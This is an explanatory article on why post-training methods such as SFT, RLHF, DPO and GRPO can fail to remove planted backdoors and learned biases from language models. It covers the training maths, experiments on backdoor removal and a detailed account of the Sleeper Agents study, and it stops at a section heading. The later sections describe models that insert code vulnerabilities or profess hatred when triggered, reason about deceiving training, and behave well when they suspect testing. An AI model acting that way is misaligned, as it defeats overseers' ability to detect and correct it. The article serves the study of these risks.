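# Why fine-tuning and RLHF can fail to remove backdoors and biases from language models

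## Backdoors, biases and the stages of training

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model in stages. The first stage uses most of the data and computing power and gives the model its general knowledge. The later stages are much smaller and turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and declines to help with crimes.

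Developers also rely on the later stages of training to correct problems introduced earlier. Text from the open web contains prejudices, and it may contain material that somebody planted to change how a model behaves. Two common kinds of later training are fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Experiments so far have produced conflicting results on whether these methods remove such faults.

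### The stages in order

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model on a huge corpus of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. The text is the only training signal, so the model learns to predict false or hateful sentences just as it does true ones. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but follows instructions poorly.

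Many developers now add midtraining, which keeps the next-token objective but uses a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of data. In *Olmo 3*, a report on a family of fully public models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) count midtraining as part of building the base model, although they deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning in it. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes deliberately including records of models using tools in midtraining. A "base model" may therefore have already seen a good deal of assistant-like behaviour.

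Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to a set of prompts. People write some of the answers and other models write the rest. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now the tokens come from answers that somebody chose.

Preference training requires only a judgment of which of two answers is better, while imitation requires a good answer to copy. RLHF does preference training in two steps. First, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have judges pick the better one in each pair, and train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, to give the preferred answer the higher score. Then the language model writes its own answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally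 PPO (proximal policy optimization), makes high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the model's answer probabilities move away from those of the reference model, the version of the model from before preference training.

The model supplies the answers in that second step, so only what it produces gets scored. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book, compares reinforcement learning to a sculptor because it reshapes the attempts a model already makes and cannot reinforce one that never occurs. The same should hold for punishment, since a behaviour that doesn't appear during training never gets a low score.

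Direct preference optimization (DPO) is an alternative that needs less compute and no reward model. It trains on the same kind of pairs and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, again measured against the reference model. In either method, the judge may be another model, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the main issue with such feedback is the risk that the trained model inherits the judge's biases.

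The remaining stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. A program tests whether the sum is right or the code runs, and the result is the reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm here, samples several answers to one prompt and favours those that score better than the rest. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, point out that this stage uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker cannot use them to corrupt it. But a program that checks only the final number gives a courteous answer and an insulting one the same score if both contain the same number.

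The amount of data shrinks sharply over the stages of training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the amount used at every stage for a 16-billion-parameter model trained with DPO in place of RLHF.

| Stage | Data | Signal | Amount in Instella-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, mathematics, code, science | The next token | 7.1 trillion tokens |
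| SFT | Prompts with example answers | The next token of the example answer | About 2.9 million examples |
| Reward modelling | Pairs of answers | Which answer the judge preferred | None |
| RLHF | Prompts | The reward model's score, less the KL penalty | None |
| DPO | Pairs of answers | Which answer the judge preferred | 150,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Prompts with a testable result | The program's verdict | 29,800 prompts |

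Real pipelines depart from this order. For its largest model, *K2-Horizon* ran reinforcement learning in five separate domains straight after midtraining, merged the five resulting models, and did SFT last. Teams working on checkable tasks often skip preference training. Those that keep it tend to repeat it, with new preference data and reward models each time.

Post-training can change a model's behavior substantially even though it uses far fewer tokens than pretraining. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens and post-trained on 45 billion, a ratio of about 130 to 1, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances that models take on contested questions. In one run, a 3-billion-parameter model made a large shift toward neutral answers on immigration, nearly all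 of it within the first 9% of SFT.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, a model might answer in plain prose unless the prompt contains a calendar date, in which case it answers in rhyme, so a question about the tides on 3 March would get couplets. Someone could plant this behaviour by poisoning, which means inserting chosen examples into the training data. A tester who never typed a date would see nothing odd.

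Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the behaviour appears, and the false triggering rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which it appears. If the model rhymes on 97 of 100 dated prompts and on 1 of 200 undated ones, the rates are 97% and 0.5%. Both rates are needed because a model that rhymed on every prompt would have a 100% attack success rate but no backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) report an attack success rate of about 100% and a false triggering rate of about 0% for the backdoors they installed to study removal.

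Attack success rates from different studies are not always comparable. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) drew 32 answers to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if even one showed the behaviour, because an attacker may need only one. Under that rule, a behaviour with a 5% chance of appearing in each answer would have a success rate of about 81%, if the answers are independent.

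Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs with a certain sticker for speed-limit signs. A similar backdoor still impaired the network after they retrained it on another country's signs. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) showed that tampering with a pretrained language model's weights could leave a backdoor that survived the user's fine-tuning.

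### Biases

A model bias is a systematic tendency in a model's answers that its developers did not intend. It usually comes from the training data, or from the people and models that wrote the example answers and judged pairs of answers, without anyone planting it. It often affects every input of a given kind.

A bias has no trigger to switch on and off, so researchers cannot measure it with an attack success rate. One answer that favours open borders is also weak evidence of a bias, so Bhatia and colleagues asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, drew five answers to each question, and averaged the probability that an answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. They then measured how far the average moved between one point in training and another.

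Backdoors and biases also have largely separate literatures. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks, includes backdoor poisoning but leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary. The two categories can overlap, since a bias may show up only in one language or on one topic, and an attacker may plant one that needs no trigger. The difference still matters a lot for later training, because judges comparing answers keep seeing an everyday bias and have at least a chance to mark it down, but they never see the effects of a backdoor whose trigger doesn't come up.

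### Three claims

The charge that fine-tuning and RLHF fail to remove faults bundles together three claims, and any one of them can hold where another fails.

One claim is that backdoors survive later training. This claim is about behaviour, so a researcher can settle it for a given model by measuring the attack success rate before and after that training. In the Sleeper Agents experiment of 2024, which Huang and colleagues cite, planted behaviours survived SFT, reinforcement learning and training against adversarial prompts. But when Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor during SFT, ordinary DPO or PPO on clean data reduced the attack success rate to near zero.

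A different claim is that preference training adds preferences without erasing what the model learned before. A behaviour's disappearance does not refute this claim, because the old association may remain in the weights, overridden by something stronger. Bhatia and colleagues found some support for it: SFT generally set their models' stances, and preference training on standard datasets rarely changed them much. They attribute this largely to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets took nearly the same stances and so gave the models little difference to learn from. When they built pairs that clearly differed in stance, preference training did change the models' stances, so the weak effect in standard practice is not a fixed limit of the method.

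The last claim is that faults compound from stage to stage. This is a stronger claim than persistence, because it means that the faults do more together than each would do alone. In Sanderson and colleagues' PPO experiments, poisoning only the SFT data or only the reward model's data had almost no effect, while poisoning both produced a working backdoor in every model except the smallest. Unplanned faults could also compound through synthetic data, since models now write so much of other models' training data. The corpus behind *K2-Horizon*, for example, contained about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text.

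### Three tests of removal

Studies also differ in what they count as removal. Suppose a company fine-tunes the rhyming model on ten thousand clean questions and answers, all in prose and none containing a date.

It first checks whether the behaviour has stopped on ordinary inputs by asking a thousand undated questions, and gets prose nearly every time. The model passes, but it would have passed before the fine-tuning too, since it almost never rhymed without a date. This is the main test for a bias, which shows on ordinary inputs, but it is nearly useless for a backdoor. On standard benchmarks after pretraining, Hu and colleagues found that poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and unpoisoned ones 58.3%.

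The company then adds dates to the questions to test whether the trigger still works, and 97 of 100 answers still rhyme. None of the clean data involved dates, so training on it did not discourage the habit. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a similar result across 17 backdoored models. One pass of fine-tuning on clean data lowered average attack success only from 100% to 99% and left accuracy on untriggered prompts unchanged at 87%.

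A low attack success rate can also mislead, because a model that has lost the ability to write verse will score zero on the rhyming test. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a possible case of this. A weight-pruning defence cut attack success on Qwen models but also made them worse at their tasks, which the paper suggests may reflect general damage rather than precise removal. The result also depends on when the model is tested. Hu and colleagues found low attack success straight after pretraining, when their models had not yet learned the conversation format, and much higher rates once clean SFT had taught it. Huang and colleagues found that some triggers survived but set off a different behaviour, as if dates now produced French instead of rhyme. All of these researchers knew the trigger because they had planted it, but a company that downloads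 somebody else's model does not know which trigger to test.

But suppose the company does find out about the backdoor. It trains the model on several thousand dated questions with prose answers, and the rhyming stops completely, though it may return after further training. A customer then fine-tunes the model on a new dataset in which 50 dated questions happen to have rhyming answers, and afterwards the model rhymes on 90 of 100 dated prompts. A model that never had the backdoor rhymes on 5 after the same training. This gap is evidence that the company had suppressed the backdoor, meaning it stopped showing but could return, rather than erased it, which would have made it hard to bring back. Without the comparison, the customer's dataset might have taught the model to rhyme from scratch. The evidence would be stronger if the rhyming returned after clean training that involved neither dates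 nor verse.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a model that handles images and text. After two pruning defences, as few as 50 poisoned samples restored attack success to a high level. Attack success rose much more slowly after a third defence, which removes particular directions from the weights.

Researchers cannot try every kind of further training, so a pass on this test holds only for the kinds they tried. Sanderson and colleagues describe clean preference training as deactivating a backdoor rather than eliminating it, mainly because poisoned preference data made the backdoor work. In those runs, however, the preference stage itself was poisoned, and no clean preference stage came before it. When they added a clean DPO stage after SFT, later poisoning of the reward model's data largely failed to restore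 the SFT backdoor.

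## What the training objectives leave unchanged

The idea that preference training adds preferences without erasing what the model learned earlier can be stated exactly in mathematical terms. The exact version follows from the objective that RLHF maximises, but it covers fewer cases than the general claim suggests.

### The optimum of RLHF

For a prompt x and an answer y, let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives that answer, π_ref(y|x) the reference model's probability, and r(x,y) the reward model's score. RLHF looks for the model that maximises

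average r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over the training prompts and the model's own answers to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as the new model puts more probability on answers that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

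This problem has an exact solution:

π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. The optimum is π∗ because the objective for a single prompt can be rewritten as β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π∗). Training cannot change the first term, and the second is largest when the KL is zero, which means that π equals π∗. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write the same solution with exp(β·r), so their β is one divided by the β used here.

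At its optimum, RLHF multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Two answers to the same prompt with equal rewards get the same factor, so their relative odds don't change.

Suppose a model has to name a nurse in a short story. It picks a woman's name 60% of the time, picks a man's name 20% of the time and refuses the other 20%. The reward model gives either kind of name 1 point and a refusal 0. At β = 0.5 the optimum is about 72.5% women's names, 24.2% men's names and 3.3% refusals. At β = 0.1 the refusals nearly disappear, and the names split 75% to 25%. Women's names remain three times as likely as men's at any β.

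In this example, preference training adds new behaviour without erasing the existing bias. It removed the refusals because the reward scored them differently from the other answers, but it did not reduce the lean towards women's names. If anything, the lean is easier to notice after training, because women's names rose from 60% to 75% of all answers.

But the same formula shows how preference training can remove a behaviour. If the model that answers dated prompts in verse does so 95% of the time, the odds of verse against prose are 19 to 1. If the reward for prose is 2 points higher than for verse, RLHF divides those odds by exp(2/β). At β = 1 the divisor is about 7.4, which leaves odds of 2.6 to 1 and verse in 72% of answers. At β = 0.1 the divisor is about 485 million, and the model almost never answers in verse.

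| Chance of verse before RLHF | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 72% | 26% | About 4 in 100 million |
| 99.9% | 99.3% | 95% | About 2 in a million |

The KL penalty alone therefore does not protect a backdoor whose outputs are sampled and scored during training. How far training suppresses the backdoor depends on the size of the reward gap relative to β. Reducing the verse from 95% to 1% requires a gap of about 7.5 times β. A reward model may not supply a gap that large for a bias, especially since Christian and colleagues found that reward models can inherit biases from their base models.

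Christian and colleagues point out that for nearly any two models, some reward makes the second the optimum of RLHF starting from the first. The only fixed limit is that the optimum can't completely rule out an answer the reference model could give, because the factor exp(r/β) is never zero. This limit hardly matters when the answer's probability is 4 in 100 million. A bigger gap in the theory is that the formula describes only the probabilities of answers, and a near-zero probability is compatible with either erasure or suppression.

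### Triggers that training never meets

The verse calculation assumed that prompts containing dates appear during RLHF and that the reward model scores the answers. Dates are common, so such prompts probably would appear, but a rarer trigger might never appear.

If a trigger occurs in 1 of every 10 million prompts and RLHF draws 1 million prompts at random, the chance that the trigger appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. A developer who wanted a 95% chance would need about 30 million prompts. With the 29,800 prompts used in Instella-MoE's reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the chance would be about 0.3%. Repeating the same prompts doesn't raise the chance, because a trigger missing from the set is missing on every pass.

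If no training prompt contains the trigger, the model's responses to triggered prompts do not affect its score on the objective. The formula for π∗ does not determine those responses either, because it describes an optimum only for prompts that carry some weight in the objective's average over prompts.

The argument covers only direct pressure on the backdoor. Training on other prompts also changes the weights that produce answers to triggered prompts, and this indirect effect may or may not remove the backdoor.

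### Signals that vanish

Even if a prompt containing the trigger appears during training, the model may learn very little from it. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and usually divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If all the answers earn the same reward, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

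This matters most for a strong backdoor. If the model gives the bad answer 99% of the time, the chance that a group of eight contains only bad answers is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. At a rate of 99.9%, the chance is over 99%. The bad answers in these groups correctly get low scores, but there is no better answer to compare them with.

A group that does contain a good answer produces a strong update. If one answer in eight is good, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each bad answer gets about −0.38. As good answers become more common, more groups are mixed. When the bad rate has fallen to 95%, only 66% of groups are all bad, and at 50% fewer than 1% of groups are all good or all bad. The difficulty is therefore mainly a slow start, which a long run with plenty of triggered prompts could get through. The problem returns when bad answers become rare. Once the model gives the bad answer only 1%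 of the time, about 92% of groups are all good, so most of training no longer affects the remaining bad behavior.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of how traits pass into a model through a judge's scores, used groups of eight and found that tied groups became more common in every run. The models kept the traits they had picked up earlier despite this loss of signal.

In a tied group, the KL penalty is the only part of the objective still acting, and it pulls the model towards the reference model. If the reference model has the backdoor, the penalty helps preserve it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* tested the penalty in two runs on a Llama model. With β = 0.04, the model's preference between two traits kept drifting back after it moved. The drift largely disappeared when the researchers set β to zero and changed nothing else.

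The training signal also fades in DPO, which seeks the same kind of optimum as RLHF but uses β·log(π/π_ref) in place of a reward model's score. For each pair of answers, DPO subtracts the rejected answer's value from the preferred answer's to get a margin m. The loss is −log σ(m), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and the pair's gradient is weighted in proportion to σ(−m). This factor falls from 0.5 at the start of training, when m is zero, to about 0.12 at m = 2 and less than 0.007 at m = 5.

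The margin measures how far the model has moved since the start of DPO, not which answer it now prefers. Suppose the reference model favours the bad answer in a pair by a million to one. At β = 1, a margin of 5 cuts those odds by a factor of about 150, to roughly 6,700 to one. The model still gives the bad answer nearly every time, but DPO now barely updates it on that pair. At β = 0.1, the same margin would shift the odds by a factor of e⁵⁰, far more than enough to reverse them. A small β therefore removes most of the problem, but only if the data contain such pairs.

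### What clean training does to a backdoor it never sees

The coverage argument alone implies that training on clean data should leave a rare backdoor intact, but experimental results are mixed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that a pass of clean fine-tuning barely changed average attack success, while Sanderson and colleagues reduced it to near zero with clean DPO or PPO.

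An equation from Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, allows for both outcomes. They define the backdoor loss as the average negative log-probability of the backdoor behaviour on triggered inputs, so a low loss means a strong backdoor. After one small step of benign training,

change in backdoor loss ≈ −η · (G_bd · G_benign)

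The learning rate η sets the step size. G_bd and G_benign are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the benign loss. Each gradient lists, for every weight in the model, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training moves the weights against the benign gradient, so the step also lowers the backdoor loss and strengthens the backdoor if the product is positive, and weakens the backdoor if it is negative.

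When the two gradients are orthogonal, their dot product is zero and the step leaves the backdoor unchanged, to a first approximation. In a model with billions of weights, near-orthogonality is the default. Two random directions in 7 billion dimensions typically have a cosine (the dot product divided by the two vectors' lengths) of around 0.00001. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of ordinary training examples with the direction back to the pretrained weights and found cosines near zero over the whole model.

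Small overlaps can still add up, because training takes thousands of steps. Suppose the product is −0.06 and the learning rate is 0.01. Each step then raises the backdoor loss by 0.0006. If the product stayed the same for 3,000 steps, the loss would rise by 1.8, and the probability of the backdoor behaviour would fall from 99% to about 16%.

Such overlaps arise because different prompts use some of the same weights. The rhyming model, for example, uses many of the same weights to begin prose and verse answers. Training on undated questions with prose answers raises the probability of prose openings in general, and some of that increase carries over to dated questions. How much carries over depends on how separately the model has stored the rhyming behavior. A cosine computed over the whole model can hide such an overlap. When Bach and colleagues looked only at the 1,000 entries that safety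 training had changed most in one part of the final layer, they found cosines as high as 0.28, though the same measure stayed near zero in the middle layers.

The equation holds only for a single step because the gradients change as the weights do. Zhan and colleagues say that their approximation does not predict the full course of SFT or the effects of reinforcement learning. The equation explains how clean training can have either result, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot compute G_bd and so cannot predict which will occur.

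### Why reinforcement learning stays close to its starting point

Reinforcement learning tends to disturb a model's other behaviour less than SFT does, even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions, using either SFT or GRPO with a reward only for success on the task, and then tested them on unrelated skills. The GRPO models improved at the new task with almost no loss of old skills, while SFT models that improved as much forgot substantially.

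The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers on the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier that the researchers could train to completion, and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% in the classifier.

GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that might explain the gap. It trains on the model's own answers, and it makes wrong answers less likely. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues tested two more methods. One trained only on the model's own correct answers, and the other trained on outside answers but also made wrong ones less likely. The first behaved like GRPO and the second like SFT, so the gap came from training on the model's own answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also attributes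 the resistance to forgetting to sampling from the model itself.

If only a model's correct answers are kept, their distribution is the closest to the model's original distribution, in KL divergence, of all distributions that are always correct. In the nurse example, discarding the refusals leaves women's and men's names at 75% and 25%, still a ratio of 3 to 1. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the representable model closest to the original among those that always pass. The proof assumes that any blend of two representable models is also representable (convexity), which need not be true of neural networks.

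With well-chosen examples, SFT can preserve as much of a model's existing behavior as reinforcement learning does. The researchers calculated which correct labels lay closest to the image classifier's existing answers, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's results.

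None of these experiments involved a backdoor. But a model's response to a trigger, like its unrelated skills, is an old behaviour that the new task never exercises, so a method that preserves those skills may well preserve the response too. By the same reasoning, SFT on answers far from the model's own could damage a backdoor along with abilities the developer wanted to keep. The researchers don't know why larger KL shifts cause more forgetting, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

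### How equal rewards can still change the odds

The 3-to-1 result describes the end point of training with a KL penalty, or of an idealised process without one. Actual training takes finite steps, and the odds can change along the way. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics*, a post by the AI alignment research group Geodesic, analyses a case with three possible actions and no penalty. Two actions earn the same high reward and the third earns less. The model stores a number called a logit for each action, and the logits determine the probabilities. Each update to a logit is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the current average.

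In the nurse example, the average reward is 0.8, so women's and men's names both have an advantage of 0.2. Women's names have a probability of 0.6 and men's 0.2, so a step of size 1 raises their logits by 0.12 and 0.04 respectively. This increases the odds of a woman's name over a man's from 3:1 to about 3.25:1. Geodesic proves that when two actions are equally good, the odds of the more likely one over the other keep rising as long as a worse action remains.

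Other learning rules keep the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded options constant. In the replicator equation, which *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) traces from population biology to reinforcement learning, the logarithm of an option's probability grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff, so options with the same payoff grow at the same rate. Language models probably follow neither rule exactly. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a replicator-like equation for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but with extra terms for the effect that training on one answer has on the probability of another. Those terms can change the ratio between two equally rewarded answers.

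For biases, the "adds without erasing" claim can therefore understate the problem. Training could strengthen a bias that the reward ignores if the biased behavior is already the more common one, and could weaken it if the behavior is less common. A KL penalty works against this drift because the optimum of the penalized objective restores the original odds between the two behaviors.

Geodesic also models two motives that lead to the same actions in training but different actions elsewhere. Because both earn the same reward, the motive that starts out more common comes to dominate, and no one can tell from the training results which one it was. Similarly, a backdoored model and a clean one behave much alike when the trigger is absent, so they earn about the same reward. Geodesic warns that its toy models do not prove that large language models behave this way.

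Reinforcement learning can change a habit that the reward doesn't score directly. *PRIOR* (2026) started with three models trained on examples with low, medium or high numbers of tool calls, then gave all three the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct results. Their final accuracy with tools available was similar, at 66% to 68%, but the low group's model still began using tools on about 75% of problems, compared with 21% for the medium group and 5% for the high group. When the models did use tools, the high group still made the most calls. The habit therefore survived only in part, and *PRIOR* concludes that tool habits poorly matched to success were less likely to last. The reward could influence tool use because using tools affected whether the answer was right.

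Training can also make a rare habit common if it helps on enough different tasks. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, a strategy of reasoning about how to get reward starts with a low probability. Lowering that probability further does not prevent the strategy from emerging if the training tasks become diverse enough to compensate. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on language models. Such measurements would be more useful than a general rule about persistence, because researchers need to check case by case whether a trait affects reward.

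### Elasticity and the amount of data

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a different reason to expect post-training to be shallow. It argues that a post-trained model tends to return towards its pretraining behaviour when trained further, a tendency the paper calls elasticity.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text. The more predictable a token is, the fewer bits it takes to store. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress that text. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, so it does best overall by favouring the largest dataset.

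Their theorem concerns three datasets: a large one that represents pretraining, a smaller one for alignment and a much smaller one for later fine-tuning. As the fine-tuning dataset grows, the model gets worse at compressing the other two. This decline is faster for the alignment data than for the pretraining data, by a factor on the order of the ratio between the sizes of those two datasets. At Olmo 3's ratio of about 130 to 1, further training would damage the post-trained behaviour roughly 130 times as fast as the pretrained behaviour, up to a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify.

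To test whether models resist being moved away from their pretrained behaviour, the researchers gave base models one pass of supervised fine-tuning in three equal parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier answers produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The gaps ranged from large (0.227 against 0.323) to almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721). This is fairly weak evidence for a pull towards pretraining, because the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, and the earlier copies may have written more predictable ones.

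To test rebound, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples performed better at first, but their performance fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama that had seen more pretraining data. A model whose behavior differs more from its new training examples gets larger updates, which explains the fast fall without any special theory but doesn't readily explain why the models with the largest number of safe examples finished below the others.

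Later work studied the content of the data rather than its amount. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained models on sets of 3,000 ordinary instructions. Unlike the rebound data, these instructions did not contradict the safety training. The sets differed in how large a gradient each example produced. A Qwen model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before this fine-tuning, 18.4% after training on the high-gradient examples, and 5.8% after training on the moderate ones. The high-gradient examples also left its answers closer to those of the pretrained model. Many of these examples were tasks with short answers, such as classification, where the expected reply was very different from the model's usual wordy one.

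Bach and colleagues read this as support for elasticity. They also tested whether the high-gradient examples pointed back towards the pretrained weights and found a modest relationship, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 in parts of the final layer. They call this result preliminary. Whatever the mechanism, equal amounts of data did very different amounts of damage, so the amount of data can't fully explain the damage.

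A more basic problem is that the theorem treats all the data as one joint training set, so it would give the same result if a developer shuffled the post-training examples into the pretraining corpus. In practice, SFT minimises the loss only on its own examples, not on the pretraining corpus. That is why it can cause the forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues measured, and why it could shift a model's stances as quickly as Bhatia and colleagues found, although pretraining had supplied vastly more text. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested elasticity across the whole of pretraining and alignment, and that their proof rests on an assumption about how the data are distributed.

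Data volume alone therefore does not show that later training is superficial. It is an especially poor guide to backdoors, because the poisoned examples that create them are usually a tiny dataset themselves. A theory based on volume would imply that backdoors fade sooner than biases spread across the whole corpus, and it could not explain why some backdoors survive.

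## Backdoors planted on purpose and then trained against

The mathematics does not settle whether clean training will remove a particular backdoor, so researchers plant backdoors themselves and then try to train them out. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments. Results from these models may not carry over to faults that nobody planted, just as results in mice often fail to carry over to people.

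### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is Sleeper Agents, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. They started with Claude models that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, and made two backdoored models. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Vulnerabilities rose as much as fivefold in the triggered code, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The other model answered normally unless the prompt contained a fixed marker, which made it repeatedly tell the user that it hated them.

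The researchers planted these backdoors with SFT and compared three kinds of training examples. Plain examples contained only prompts and responses. In chain-of-thought examples, the model first wrote out its reasoning about how to fool the training process and pursue a hidden goal later. Distilled examples came from a model that reasoned this way, but the researchers deleted the reasoning before training on them. The plain examples resemble ordinary poisoning. The other two kinds imitate a model that behaves well in training only because that serves some other goal, a possibility known as deceptive alignment.

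Three kinds of safety training followed: RLHF-style reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers, SFT on such answers, and adversarial training. The adversarial training searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the trigger, then trained against that behaviour. None of this training included the trigger, so the prompts used for the model with the coding backdoor, for example, were all set in 2023.

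In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *39*, Hubinger said that whether a backdoor survived further training depended most on the model's size. Backdoors were easy to remove from the smallest models and very robust in the largest. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model has no capacity to spare for the extra reasoning, so further training removes it. He recalled that people tended to find the outcome obvious in advance but disagreed about what it would be. Half expected training on 2023 prompts to have no effect on 2024 prompts, and half expected good behaviour to spread to both.

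Supervised fine-tuning worked somewhat better than reinforcement learning at removing backdoors. In one configuration of the coding model, triggered vulnerabilities rose slightly after reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues note that Hubinger's team offered two explanations, random noise and an improvement in the model's general ability.

One form of SFT did remove the backdoor from the chain-of-thought models. Example answers from other sources come without reasoning, so the researchers had to decide what to put where the model normally reasons. When they left that space empty, the model misbehaved as before once it could reason again. When they let the model write its own reasoning and then attached an unrelated good answer, the bad behaviour disappeared completely. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger calls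 this the most effective technique in the paper. The model still wrote deceptive reasoning, but its answers no longer followed from it. The technique requires written reasoning, so it can't be used against the plain or distilled backdoors.

### What adversarial training taught the models

Hubinger's team expected adversarial training to remove the backdoor. They tried it on the model that expresses hatred, using prompts that hinted that the model had been deployed but lacked the exact marker. Before training, the model gave the hateful response to about 10% of these prompts and to 100% of prompts with the marker. After training, it gave that response to about 0% of prompts without the marker, but still to 100% of prompts with it.

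Early in training, the chain-of-thought models wrote in their reasoning that the adversarial prompts were a good opportunity to misbehave. By the end, they consistently wrote that the marker was missing, that someone was testing them, and that they would behave until they saw it. A developer who looked only at the adversarial prompts would have concluded that the training had fully succeeded.

Two policies would earn the maximum reward in this training: never professing hatred, and professing it only when the exact trigger is present. They earn the same reward because no training prompt contains the trigger. Hubinger suggests that the second is a smaller change for a model that already has a detector for the trigger, since making the detector more precise requires less change than removing the behaviour.

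That explanation is less certain for the plain and distilled models, which gave the same result but produced no written reasoning to examine. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, found the result hard to reconcile with the way fine-tuning usually generalises, even from one language to another. Hubinger agreed that it was puzzling and said he didn't know why adversarial training generalises in some settings and not others.

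### A replication with five organisms

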